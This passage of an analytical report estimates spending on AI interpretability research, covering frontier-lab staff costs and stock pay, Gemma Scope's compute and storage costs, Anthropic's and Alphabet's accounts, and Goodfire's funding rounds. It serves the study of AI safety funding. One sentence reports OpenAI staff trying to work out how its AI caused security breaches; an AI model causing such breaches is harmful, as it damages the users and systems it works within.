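| OpenAI | 5 to 20, all safety staff | 2023 | McAleese's guess | A rough ceiling for 2023 |

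This estimate has no team sizes for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and inventing them would make the total look more precise than it is. Every ten people on a missing team would add $6 million a year at $600,000 per person, or $20 million at $2 million per person.

### Counting authors

It is tempting to fill these gaps by counting the names on each lab's papers. This method can err in both directions.

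Author lists include collaborators whom the lab doesn't employ. MATS reports that Nanda has worked with about 60 of its scholars, who are trainees rather than DeepMind staff. Assigning all of Nanda's co-authors to DeepMind could overstate the team's size several times over. It could also count some people twice, since philanthropic grants help pay for MATS. Checking each author's stated affiliation removes some of these errors, but people change jobs between doing the research and publishing it.

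Author lists also miss employees. Anthropic's April 2024 notes describe a team of 17 and name 13 different authors across their posts. If all 13 belonged to the team, the bylines left out 4 members, or nearly a quarter. Those left out could be engineers who maintain the team's software, managers, or recent hires with nothing to publish yet. A single research paper would probably leave out more, since these notes cover nine separate topics.

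The two errors won't necessarily cancel out. The estimate will be too high for a lab that works with many outside students and too low for one that relies on a large engineering staff.

Lists of people associated with a research area are even less suitable for estimating staff costs. The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* has one for pragmatic interpretability, though it wasn't made for this purpose. Its ten names include Nanda, but also Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers.

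Research output is a similarly weak guide to staff numbers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed the technical safety research of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A review like this can show which topics the labs publish on, but estimating staff numbers from it requires knowing how much work each paper took and how much research the lab left unpublished. Anthropic lists 35 interpretability posts on its research pages and 50 on alignment, but its alignment team isn't necessarily 43% larger, because one post might report a week's work and another a year's.

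### What a person costs

Anthropic's 17-person team of April 2024 cost about $10 million a year, assuming $600,000 per person. A team of 50 would cost $30 million a year at the same rate, or $100 million assuming $2 million per person. The lower assumption comes from McAleese's model, and the higher one represents a well-paid researcher with a lot of stock.

An Anthropic job advert provides somewhat firmer evidence, offering an interpretability research manager a base salary of $340,000 to $425,000, plus equity and benefits. Adding McAleese's 30% for taxes and benefits gives about $440,000 to $550,000, before any stock or office costs. The advert is weaker evidence of the pay of ordinary team members, who may earn less than a manager, though some senior researchers may earn more.

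The best evidence on total pay comes from Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, the amended prospectus it filed on 2 November 2026 for its planned public share sale. IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Business Insider's coverage, gives the figures for the third quarter. Anthropic spent over $1.7 billion on its 5,300 employees, including $1.1 billion in stock and $0.6 billion in salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

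Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts Anthropic's average cost per employee at $106,920 per month, or about $1.28 million per year. Roughly $830,000 of the annual cost is stock, and the other $450,000 is everything else.

This average is probably a little low, because it divides the quarter's costs by the number of employees at the end of the quarter, when the company was largest. IT之家 also reports $4.8 billion of personnel costs for the first nine months of 2026. If staff numbers rose by the same amount each month from the end of 2024, Anthropic employed about 4,400 people on average during those nine months, at an annual cost of about $1.5 million per person.

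The company-wide average also may not apply to interpretability researchers. It includes many employees in less specialised jobs, and Kabir notes that competition for AI specialists has pushed their total annual pay into seven figures. But some interpretability staff are engineers or managers whose pay may be closer to the average. The average is a better starting point than a guess, but it's more likely to be too low than too high.

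Applying an overhead multiplier of two to the $1.28 million would count taxes and benefits twice, since the accounts already include them. It would also add overhead on stock, although office costs don't rise with an employee's stock pay.

Overhead is better calculated on cash pay alone. If taxes and benefits add 30%, the $450,000 includes about $350,000 of salary and bonus. Multiplying that by MIRI's 1.6 gives a full cost of about $560,000 without stock, or $1.39 million with $830,000 of stock.

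| Basis for the cost | Cost per person | 17 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's 2023 assumption | $600,000 | $10 million | $30 million |
| Anthropic's 2026 average, without stock | $560,000 | $9.5 million | $28 million |
| Anthropic's 2026 average, with stock | $1.39 million | $24 million | $70 million |
| High assumption | $2 million | $34 million | $100 million |

McAleese's figure holds up surprisingly well if stock is excluded. The entries that combine 17 people with 2026 pay describe a team that hasn't grown since April 2024, which is very unlikely, so they are useful mainly for separating the effect of pay from the effect of headcount. For 2024, $10 million is a fair estimate of the cost without stock, and for 2026 the 50-person column is more realistic.

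### How to count stock awards

Including stock raises the estimated cost of a 50-person team from $28 million to $70 million. No other choice about pay changes the estimate as much, and the effect of including stock has grown recently. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $1.9 billion more on stock awards in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but only $510 million more on cash pay, so an estimate based on salaries would miss most of the increase.

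The $830,000 is an accounting expense. Accountants generally value a stock award on the day the company grants it, then spread that value over the period the employee has to stay to earn it. If the share price rises later, the award becomes worth more to the employee, but the expense normally stays the same.

Anthropic made interpretability a central part of its research from the beginning, so some members of the team probably joined when the shares were worth very little. Their early awards may have made them extremely rich while adding little to the company's expenses. A researcher who joined in 2026 could have a much smaller fortune and still add more to those expenses. The team's stock expense therefore depends on when its members joined and whether they have received new awards since, neither of which is public.

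The stock can also be valued at its market price. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, estimates that employees held about $232 billion in stock at that price, or roughly $44 million each. At that average, a 50-person interpretability team would hold $2.2 billion, more than Anthropic spent on its entire staff in the third quarter.

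That number is useless as an estimate of annual spending. The awards built up over several years, and most of their value comes from the rise in the share price, which Anthropic didn't pay for. The total also includes the price employees must pay for some of the shares, so their real gain is smaller. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) shows that about 1.77 billion of the 2.8 billion shares are tied to options, which let employees buy shares at a fixed price. The other 1.03 billion are tied to restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares once the employee meets certain conditions.

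According to Fore, at least 400 early employees will be worth $100 million or more, so the typical employee probably has much less than the average of $44 million.

Reported pay packages can overstate annual staff costs, because large packages usually pay out over several years and people who leave early tend to lose part of them. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and who left after a year. Counting the full package as one year's pay would be the same mistake as counting a four-year grant entirely in the year of the award.

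Whether to include stock depends on what the comparison is for. Philanthropic grants are paid in cash, so the $28 million cash figure is closer to what a foundation would recognise as spending. Stock is still a cost, because it gives employees part of the company that would otherwise belong to other shareholders. A foundation that tried to hire the same 50 people for $28 million would probably fail, since many of them would have to give up valuable shares. For a donor deciding whether to compete with labs for researchers, the $70 million figure, which includes stock, is more relevant.

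Other labs may not have the same staff costs as Anthropic. Nanda is based in London, and McAleese assumed that safety researchers at DeepMind earned little more than half as much as those at Anthropic. Ten people at DeepMind would cost $4 million a year under McAleese's assumptions, compared with about $14 million at Anthropic's 2026 average, including stock.

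## Computing costs and what company accounts disclose

Multiplying headcount by pay gives a lab's staff costs but leaves out its research computing. This omission matters more for interpretability than for most office work, because researchers have to run the models they study, often on billions of words of text. They may then store the results and train further networks on them. Two teams of the same size can therefore have very different costs.

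Google DeepMind has published enough about one large project, Gemma Scope, for outsiders to estimate its computing cost. For most other work, they have only company accounts, which are much less informative.

### What the computing is for

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Some interpretability methods need only a modest number of activations. Probes, for example, are small and quick to train, while sparse autoencoders take much more computing power.

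A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and to rebuild the activations from those features. Researchers work out what a feature represents, such as the presence of an idiom, by reading the texts that activate it.

An autoencoder with a larger dictionary of features can capture more of what the model represents, but training it means adjusting more numbers at every step. According to Anthropic's April 2024 research notes, all else equal, the computing required is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so doubling both quadruples it. By then Anthropic was training autoencoders with millions of features.

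### The price of Gemma Scope

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of small Google models that anyone can download. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions that use more or fewer features at a time. They cover every layer of two of the models and three layers of a third.

Training an autoencoder with about 131,000 features would cost a customer renting Google's chips about $390. The autoencoder took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations on eight TPUv3 chips. It trained on 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about 1.95 million batches. That takes about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. Google has rented out these chips in devices of four for $8 an hour.

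The widest autoencoders had eight times as many features and trained on twice as many tokens, so by Anthropic's rule each would cost 16 times as much, or about $6,200. The narrowest had an eighth of the features and trained on half the tokens, so each would cost about $24. These figures assume that the chips are equally efficient for autoencoders of every size, which isn't quite true.

Lieberum and colleagues report that the whole Gemma Scope project used over 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so Gemma Scope took at least 6.3 × 10²². Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the figure as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, which has 9.2 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. At the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token,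 15% comes to 6.7 × 10²². The two figures are close, which makes an error in either somewhat less likely.

Turning operations into dollars takes three more numbers:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed per hour × share of that speed achieved) × price per chip-hour

A TPUv3 chip can perform at most 123 trillion operations per second, and Lieberum and colleagues achieved about 51% of that in the run described above. At that rate, the project needed about 280,000 chip-hours, which would cost $560,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

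Newer chips would do the same work for less money. Google Cloud lists its v5p chip, which is almost four times as fast as the TPUv3, at prices starting at $4.20 an hour. *KI-Chips*, a report by the German technology news site heise, gives a top speed of 918 trillion operations per second for Google's later Trillium chip. Trillium cost $2.97 an hour on demand in Amsterdam, or $2.08 for customers who committed to a year.

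The project also saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. The total is so large because every token produces thousands of numbers at each position in the model that the researchers study. For 8 billion tokens, activations from a single position in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage at about $0.02 per gibibyte per month, so storing 20 pebibytes would cost about $420,000 a month. Lieberum and colleagues discuss keeping activations for 10 to 100 days, and the table uses those periods as its lower and upper limits.

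| Item | Assumption | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|
| Training | TPUv3, $2.00 per chip-hour | $560,000 |
| Training | TPU v5p, $4.20 per chip-hour | $310,000 |
| Training | Trillium, $2.97 per chip-hour | $110,000 |
| Training | Trillium with a one-year commitment, $2.08 per chip-hour | $78,000 |
| Storage | 20 pebibytes for 10 days | $140,000 |
| Storage | 20 pebibytes for 100 days | $1.4 million |

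The total ranges from $0.2 million, with the cheapest training and shortest storage, to $1.9 million, with the most expensive training and longest storage. DeepMind trained most of the autoencoders on TPUv3 and some of the widest on v5p, so the first two rows are closest to what it did. The Trillium rows better approximate the cost of repeating the project on later chips.

On McAleese's assumptions, ten people at DeepMind would cost $4 million a year. Gemma Scope's computing would add between 5% and 50% to that, so it probably cost less than the people did.

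The true total may be higher, because researchers usually run many experiments before the final version. Judging by their features and tokens, the released autoencoders account for most of the reported computing, so the reported figure can include few failed or exploratory runs. The storage price also excludes the servers that DeepMind set up to feed data to the chips. Training one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte from disk every second.

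### Gemma Scope 2

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the second release, is bigger and covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Its main text doesn't give the total training compute, so the calculation above can't be repeated for it.

Some of the new networks also need more computing for their size, because they track features across several layers at once. In the simplest design, every layer's features help reconstruct every other layer, and the number of operations grows with the square of the number of layers, so a network covering four layers would need about 16 times the computing of a network covering one. McDougall and colleagues used software that skips most of the unused features, which brought the growth close to linear, so four layers need about four times as much. They reduced the computing further by starting the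 multi-layer networks from single-layer ones they had already trained.

If Gemma Scope 2 took ten times as much computing as its predecessor, training it would cost $0.8 million to $5.6 million at the prices in the table. The factor of ten is an assumption, but the estimate suggests that a release on this scale could cost as much as a small team's annual pay, unlike the first one.

Adding the cost of a project like Gemma Scope to DeepMind's budget every year would be a mistake. The Gemma Scope projects were unusually large because they were meant to spare outside researchers the expense of training their own autoencoders. DeepMind's interpretability team has since said that it prefers simple methods where they work better, and many of those need little computing. However, the Gemma models are small. Studying a lab's most capable model requires running a far larger one, and its activations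 are probably longer lists of numbers, which would also make each autoencoder more expensive.

### List prices and a lab's own costs

Google doesn't pay itself the list price, which includes a profit margin and the cost of serving customers.

Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. That isn't true at list prices. Storing 100 tebibytes costs about $670 for 10 days and $6,700 for 100 days, while running Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens again would cost only about $1,300 on TPUv3 chips, assuming the same efficiency as before. Either storage is much cheaper inside Google than its list price, or generating activations is much less efficient than this calculation assumes. If storage is cheaper, the storage rows in the table are far too high, and the project's real cost was closer to the training rows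 alone.

Large customers also pay less than the list price. Spheron, a company that rents out computing, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic pays Google about $1.60 per chip-hour for Ironwood, a newer chip than Trillium. Google hasn't listed a price for Ironwood. Spheron gives $2.70 an hour for Trillium on demand and $1.22 with a three-year commitment, so the same type of chip can cost more than twice as much under one contract as under another.

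A lab short of computing may pay more for additional computing than its average price. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on computing under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the interpretability team had used fewer chips that quarter, Anthropic could perhaps have rented less short-term capacity. In that case, the short-term price is the relevant one for a lab deciding how much interpretability to do, although the average price is better for estimating what it spent.

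### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic first published its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October. The amendment of 2 November added third-quarter results.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the expense for the third quarter alone at $9.9 billion. Over those nine months, Anthropic spent about four times as much on compute and infrastructure as on personnel.

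| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Nine months | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | $1.3 billion |

The accounts also let readers check the $1.1 billion of stock pay that news reports gave for the third quarter. Sacra reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, a profit of about $2.5 billion, which excludes stock pay and non-cash charitable contributions. The difference between that profit and the loss of $0.57 billion is about $3.1 billion. Matching donations account for $2.0 billion of this, and the remaining $1.1 billion agrees with the reported stock pay.

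For the first half, the same subtraction gives only an upper limit on stock pay. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, which implies $2.3 billion of excluded costs, including stock pay and other items.

Sacra and EconoTimes report compute and infrastructure as a single item, which is broader than research and development. Sacra notes that the item covers more than serving customers' requests. Training new models, running experiments and answering customers' questions can all use the same kind of chip.

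Neither gives a figure for safety or interpretability. This is only weak evidence that the filing has no such figure. The filing is over 400 pages long, according to Tully, and a breakdown of research spending could easily be too minor to interest investors.

Some of the biggest numbers in the filing are multi-year commitments rather than annual spending. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 2026, while some payments are due as late as 2045.

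### Alphabet's accounts

Google DeepMind's costs are harder to find in its parent company's accounts. Until 2023, Alphabet reported DeepMind under "Other Bets", along with ventures such as self-driving cars. In its annual reports for 2023 and 2024, Alphabet includes DeepMind's costs in "Alphabet-level activities", which also covers shared AI research, philanthropy and some corporate overheads. The category's total therefore can't be used as a figure for DeepMind's budget or to estimate the spending of one of its teams.

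Alphabet spent $49.3 billion on research and development in 2024. A ten-person interpretability team at DeepMind costing $4 million would be less than 0.01% of that, and expanding the team to a hundred people would raise Alphabet's total by less than 0.1%.

### Taking a percentage of the total

Anthropic's revenue and operating loss imply total operating costs of about $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which sets an upper limit on what its interpretability team cost. That limit is far above any plausible estimate, at over 600 times the estimated pay, including stock, of a 50-person team over the same period.

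Upper limits on interpretability spending are more useful for a company's early years. Sacra reports that Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, its first major funding. Unless it had other substantial sources of money, Anthropic must have spent well under $124 million on interpretability that year, since the money also paid for training models and everything else.

The published totals don't show what share of the ceiling went to interpretability, so any percentage used to estimate it is a guess. If interpretability used 0.1% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending, that would be $19 million for the nine months. At 1% it would be $188 million. Both percentages sound modest, and either result could be mistaken for a figure from audited accounts.

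Estimating interpretability spending as a fixed percentage of computing costs may also show growth that did not happen. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion in the third. At 1%, interpretability's share would have risen from $56 million to $99 million in three months, even if the team had run the same experiments. Part of the increase would reflect the higher price of short-term computing.

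Estimating computing costs from staff costs has a similar problem. If the interpretability team had the same ratio of computing to staff costs as the whole company, a team with $70 million in annual staff costs would use more than $270 million of computing. But the company's ratio includes the chips that serve millions of customers. The team's ratio could be much lower, as Gemma Scope's probably was, or higher if the team does a lot of work on the largest models.

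Even a lab's published percentage can mislead readers who apply it elsewhere. Gemma Scope used about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B, but only about 3% as much as training the largest model in the same family, which has 27 billion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. Calculating the share of DeepMind's computing that goes to interpretability would require the chip-hours the interpretability team used in a year and the lab's total, and neither percentage provides these.

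## Venture capital and yearly spending at interpretability startups

Interpretability startups usually announce exactly how much they have raised, but not how fast they spend it. Anthropic, a frontier lab, publishes enormous totals that don't reveal its interpretability budget. Goodfire, a San Francisco company that began in June 2024, has raised far more than any other interpretability startup with published figures. Any estimate of startup spending therefore depends mostly on how long Goodfire's money lasts and how much of it pays for research.

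### Goodfire's three rounds

Goodfire announced its first round, a $7 million seed, in *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024). The money was meant to pay for more engineers and researchers and for work on the company's technology.

In April 2025 Goodfire raised another $50 million from investors including Anthropic. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, puts Goodfire's valuation in that round at $200 million. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* says the money would fund more research and Ember, a platform that lets customers inspect and adjust a model's internals. The third and largest round, in February 2026, raised $150 million from investors including former Google CEO Eric Schmidt. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* gives a valuation of $1.25 billion for that round.

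| Round | Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Not published | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | $200 million | Menlo Ventures |
| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | $1.25 billion | B Capital |

The three rounds add up to $207 million, the total listed by the job sites TrueUp and Simplify. A Bloomberg headline reproduced by Ben's Bites gives $209 million. Contrary Research puts the total before the Series B at $57.2 million, which accounts for $0.2 million of the difference. The other $1.8 million may be early money that Goodfire never announced. South Park Commons, the founders' community where Goodfire had its first office, may have provided it, since it invested in all three announced rounds. The gap is less than 1% of the total, so an estimate can use either figure.

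There is no sign that Goodfire has raised a later round. In July 2026 TrueUp still listed the February round as the most recent, and Simplify's profile, which mentions a product launch on 9 October, still lists the company at Series B with $207 million raised. Such sites can miss unannounced rounds.

### Why the valuation isn't spending

A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. If the $1.25 billion includes the new money, as announced valuations usually do, the investors paid $150 million for 12% of Goodfire. The other $1.1 billion is the value of everyone else's shares at that price, which Goodfire can't spend.

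Goodfire's valuation can also rise without the company receiving any new money. *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published by The Information in November 2026, reports that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had talked to the company several times during the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches. A price of $5 billion would be four times the February valuation and about 24 times all the capital Goodfire has raised. But a buyer pays the shareholders, so the research budget wouldn't grow unless OpenAI chose to increase it. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, the startup's costs from that date would count as frontier lab spending.

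Market-size forecasts don't measure research spending either. Contrary Research's estimate of about $10 billion for the explainable AI market in 2025 covers software sales, and most of that software has little to do with reverse-engineering neural networks.

### From a round to a year's spending

The simplest conversion spreads the capital over the time it is supposed to last and adds whatever the company earns from customers:

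annual spending = capital raised ÷ years it lasts + revenue

Goodfire would spend the $150 million at a rate of $50 million a year if it lasts three years, or $75 million a year if it lasts two. The two-to-three-year range is an assumption based on how startups commonly plan, since Goodfire hasn't said how long it expects the money to last.

Dividing a funding round by the time until the next one usually overstates a startup's spending, because companies generally raise money well before they run out, especially when investors are keen. Goodfire raised its Series A eight months after its seed, and its Series B about ten months after that. Dividing the $50 million Series A by those ten months would greatly overstate what Goodfire spent in 2025.

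Before February 2026, Goodfire had raised about $57 million and had existed for about 20 months. Ignoring revenue, it can't have spent more than $34 million a year on average, and it probably spent much less. Spending $50 million to $75 million in 2026 would therefore be a large increase.

Goodfire's revenue was probably small, at least in 2025. Contrary Research reports that Ember's highest price was $1.90 per million tokens and that each organisation could use at most 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer running at that limit continuously for a year would use about 26 billion tokens and pay about $50,000, so 20 such customers would bring in about $1 million. Goodfire may earn more from partnerships, which it negotiates separately, but no figure has been published, so the estimates below leave revenue out.

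Dividing the funding evenly across years is crude, because a company that is hiring spends more each year. Suppose the $150 million lasts three years and spending grows by half each year. Goodfire would then spend about $32 million in the first year, $47 million in the second and $71 million in the third. An even split gives $50 million a year, which would be much too high for 2026.

Money left over from earlier rounds would instead raise the estimate. If Goodfire had spent its first two rounds at the same two-to-three-year pace, it would have had $35 million to $42 million left when it raised its Series B. Spending that over the same period as the new money would increase the range from $50–75 million to $64–92 million a year.

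The next table gives Goodfire's estimated yearly spending, assuming that it spends each round at a rate that would use it up in two to three years and switches to the new rate when the next round arrives. The estimates leave out any money left over from earlier rounds. The 2026 figures run to the end of December.

| Year | Estimated spending | Round paying for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.9 to 1.3 million | Seed |
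| 2025 | $12 to 19 million | Series A |
| 2026 | $47 to 71 million | Series B |

### Counting staff instead

The other method, also used for frontier labs, is to multiply the number of staff by the full cost per person. Goodfire had 40 employees in June 2026, according to TrueUp. Simplify lists it as having 51 to 200, which may reflect later hiring or just a loose category. Built In's *Goodfire* lists only nine employees, alongside adverts posted within the previous day for a product marketing lead and a demand generation lead. A nine-person company is unlikely to need both, so that count is almost certainly out of date.

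The cost per person is less certain. In his 2023 estimate, McAleese assumed $300,000 per person at Conjecture, then the only startup on his list, and $600,000 at Anthropic and OpenAI. Goodfire competes with the labs for staff and has hired from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but startups often pay less cash and more stock. Goodfire's stock grants don't count here because they don't use investors' money.

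| Staff | At $300,000 each | At $600,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (TrueUp, June 2026) | $12 million | $24 million |
| 65 (the same 40, plus 25 jobs open in July) | $20 million | $39 million |
| 100 (assumption) | $30 million | $60 million |

At the higher cost per person, Goodfire's 40 people would cost $24 million a year, less than half of the $50 million a year that comes from spreading the $150 million Series B over three years. At that rate, the Series B would last more than six years. Investors presumably put in that much because they expected Goodfire to grow.

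Computing probably explains part of the gap, since the full cost per person excludes it. Contrary Research describes Goodfire's costs as "compute-bound". Goodfire built Ember on sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, which has nearly eight times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B, and by February 2026 it was extracting activations from a trillion-parameter model. Running a 70-billion-parameter model once over 8 billion tokens would cost only about $10,000 at the prices used for Gemma Scope, so Goodfire's computing costs depend on how many such runs it does. Unlike Google, Goodfire doesn't have its own chips, so it presumably pays close to market prices.

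The rest of the gap may be growth that hasn't happened yet, or money that Goodfire is keeping in reserve. The first method assumes that the company spends the round on schedule, while the second counts staff at one point during rapid hiring. For 2026 the staff count seems the better guide, provided that the estimate allows for some further hiring and some computing. An average of 50 people at $500,000 each would cost $25 million, and computing at half that amount would bring the total to about $38 million. Every input is a guess, but the result falls between the payroll-only estimate and the $50 million to $75 million, and it doesn't assume that a company with 40 employees in June spends as much as one with 100.

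The choice matters less over a longer period. If Goodfire spends $38 million in 2026, it will have more left for 2027 and 2028, so estimates for those years should be higher.

### How much of it is interpretability research

Goodfire's CEO, Eric Ho, calls the company an "AI interpretability research company" in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. By that description, nearly all of its spending would count as interpretability spending. But its plans for the Series B are broader. Chowdhry (2026), in *Goodfire*, lists frontier research and the next generation of the core product among the uses, without saying how Goodfire will divide the money.

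Some of the work would qualify under almost any definition. In 2025 Goodfire developed a method called SPD, which removes parts of a model one at a time to see whether the output changes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). This tests cause and effect in a model's internals, as Barez and colleagues require. Goodfire also says it will keep investing in basic research, without which it believes the field wouldn't exist.

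The scientific partnerships are a less obvious case. Goodfire studied a model that the company Prima Mente had built to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA, and found that the model relied mainly on the fragments' length. It has also worked with the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, on Evo 2, a DNA model, using sparse autoencoders to find features that match known structures in the genome. This work counts as interpretability under the broad definition, but someone estimating spending on AI safety might reasonably leave it out, since its aim is to learn about biology.

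Spending on training is even harder to classify. Goodfire reports that it halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements) by using interpretability in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding better answers. The broad definition includes this project because it uses the model's internals to change its behaviour. But most of the computing probably goes on generating answers and updating the model, as in any reinforcement learning. Goodfire says it is putting more effort into training, so its computing bill could grow quickly while the amount of new interpretability research stays about the same.

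Goodfire also spends money on selling a product, a platform called Silico. In May 2026 it announced that it had passed an outside security audit of the kind corporate customers ask for. Maintaining a product for customers isn't research, even when the product is an interpretability tool. But Goodfire's researchers also use Silico, so spending on it is hard to classify as either research or commercial work.

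The job adverts suggest that this side of the company is growing. Of the 25 posts open in July, TrueUp classed six as marketing, four as sales, three as business operations and three as human resources, which together make up nearly two-thirds of the vacancies. But vacancies only cover the roles a company has yet to fill, and Goodfire may already have hired most of its researchers. If 30 of its 40 employees did research in June, and it filled all 25 posts with researchers taking the five that aren't in any listed category, 35 of its 65 staff would do research. The share would fall from 75% to 54%.

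The low share, 40%, includes basic research and the parts of partnerships and training projects that produce new findings about a model's internals. It excludes most platform engineering and most of the computing for training. The high share, 80%, includes nearly all technical work and excludes sales, marketing and administration. Both shares are judgements that a breakdown of staff by team would quickly improve.

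| Estimate of Goodfire's annual spending | Interpretability at 40% | Interpretability at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| $38 million (staff and computing in 2026) | $15 million | $30 million |
| $50 million (Series B over three years) | $20 million | $40 million |
| $75 million (Series B over two years) | $30 million | $60 million |

The first row is the most plausible for 2026. The same shares give $5 million to $15 million for 2025 and at most about $1 million for 2024. Holding the share constant may make these earlier estimates too low, because Goodfire spent less on sales in those years.

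### The $268.5 million total

The July 2026 LessWrong dataset that gave only $1.04 million of interpretability grants also has a figure for venture capital in AI safety, $268.5 million. It is the sum of five rounds:

| Company | Amount | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | $108.5 million | Security for AI systems |
| HiddenLayer | $50 million | Detecting attacks on AI models |
| Goodfire | $50 million | Interpretability |
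| Gray Swan | $40 million | Security testing and protection |
| Lakera | $20 million | Blocking malicious prompts |

Of the five companies, only Goodfire is an interpretability company. The other four sell security, and their funding doesn't count as interpretability funding, even though some of them may read a model's internals to catch attacks. So less than a fifth of their total funding, Goodfire's included, is relevant here.

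The total also omits most of Goodfire's funding. The dataset runs to June 2026 but leaves out the company's $150 million round from that February and its 2024 seed round. Including both would raise the total to $425.5 million and Goodfire's share from 19% to 49%. Using $268.5 million as the capital behind interpretability would overstate it by only about $60 million, but that is because two larger errors partly offset each other. The figure includes $218.5 million of security funding and omits $157 million of Goodfire's.

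Even a corrected total would be capital raised over several years. Dividing it by the number of years wouldn't give annual spending, because Goodfire received nearly three-quarters of its money in one month. The dataset's author keeps this capital separate from grants because investors expect a return.

### Smaller companies and nonprofits

Tilde, which started in 2024, raised $8 million from Khosla Ventures, according to Contrary Research. It released a tool for controlling models with sparse autoencoders a week before Goodfire announced Ember, and has since moved towards infrastructure that makes such methods cheaper to train. Spread over two to three years, its capital is $2.7 million to $4 million a year, a small fraction of Goodfire's.

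Wisent, founded in 2025, edits a model's behaviour through its activations and had raised between £250,000 and £500,000 by August of that year. Even if it spent £500,000 in a single year, it would add well under $1 million to startups' yearly spending. The same list of Goodfire's competitors includes Reticular, which studies models of proteins, but gives no funding amount for it.

The list also includes Weights & Biases, whose software tracks how models train and perform. It competes with Goodfire because customers might buy its software instead, but its revenue and funding shouldn't count as interpretability spending.

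The total leaves out Guide Labs, which builds models meant to be interpretable from the start, because there is no confirmed figure for how much it raised. If it raised about as much as Tilde, it would add $3 million or $4 million a year. Leap Labs is also a company, but its only confirmed funding, including the grant to its founder, Jessica Rumbelow, is philanthropic and already counted under grants.

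Conjecture matters mainly for the earlier years. It published interpretability research in 2022, then turned to building AI systems whose reasoning people could follow. Its $25 million from investors, spread over two to three years, would come to $8 million to $12.5 million a year. McAleese estimated that its safety staff cost $1.2 million to $5.5 million in 2023. As with Goodfire, the estimate based on capital is much higher than the one based on staff, partly because capital also pays for products and computing. If interpretability made up half of the safety work, it cost $0.6 million to $2.8 million, though half may be too high by 2023.

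Transluce and Decode Research, two of the new interpretability organisations in 2024, are nonprofits, although the LessWrong dataset lists them among the startups. They have no shares to sell, so donations to them belong under philanthropy, as do grants to Timaeus and EleutherAI. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. But it has shareholders who hope to make money, so its spending belongs with the startups.

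## Money that crosses between the three sources

Goodfire's shareholders include Anthropic, which has its own interpretability team, and Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, offers grants for interpretability. Adding up the money from labs, donors and startups can therefore count the same dollar twice. To avoid this, the estimator has to credit each dollar either to whoever first supplied it or to whoever finally spent it.

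### First supplier or final spender

In a variation on the example of the invented foundation, startup and lab from the start of the comparison, the lab also supplies half of the startup's $6 million a year.

| Method | Lab | Startup | Foundation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
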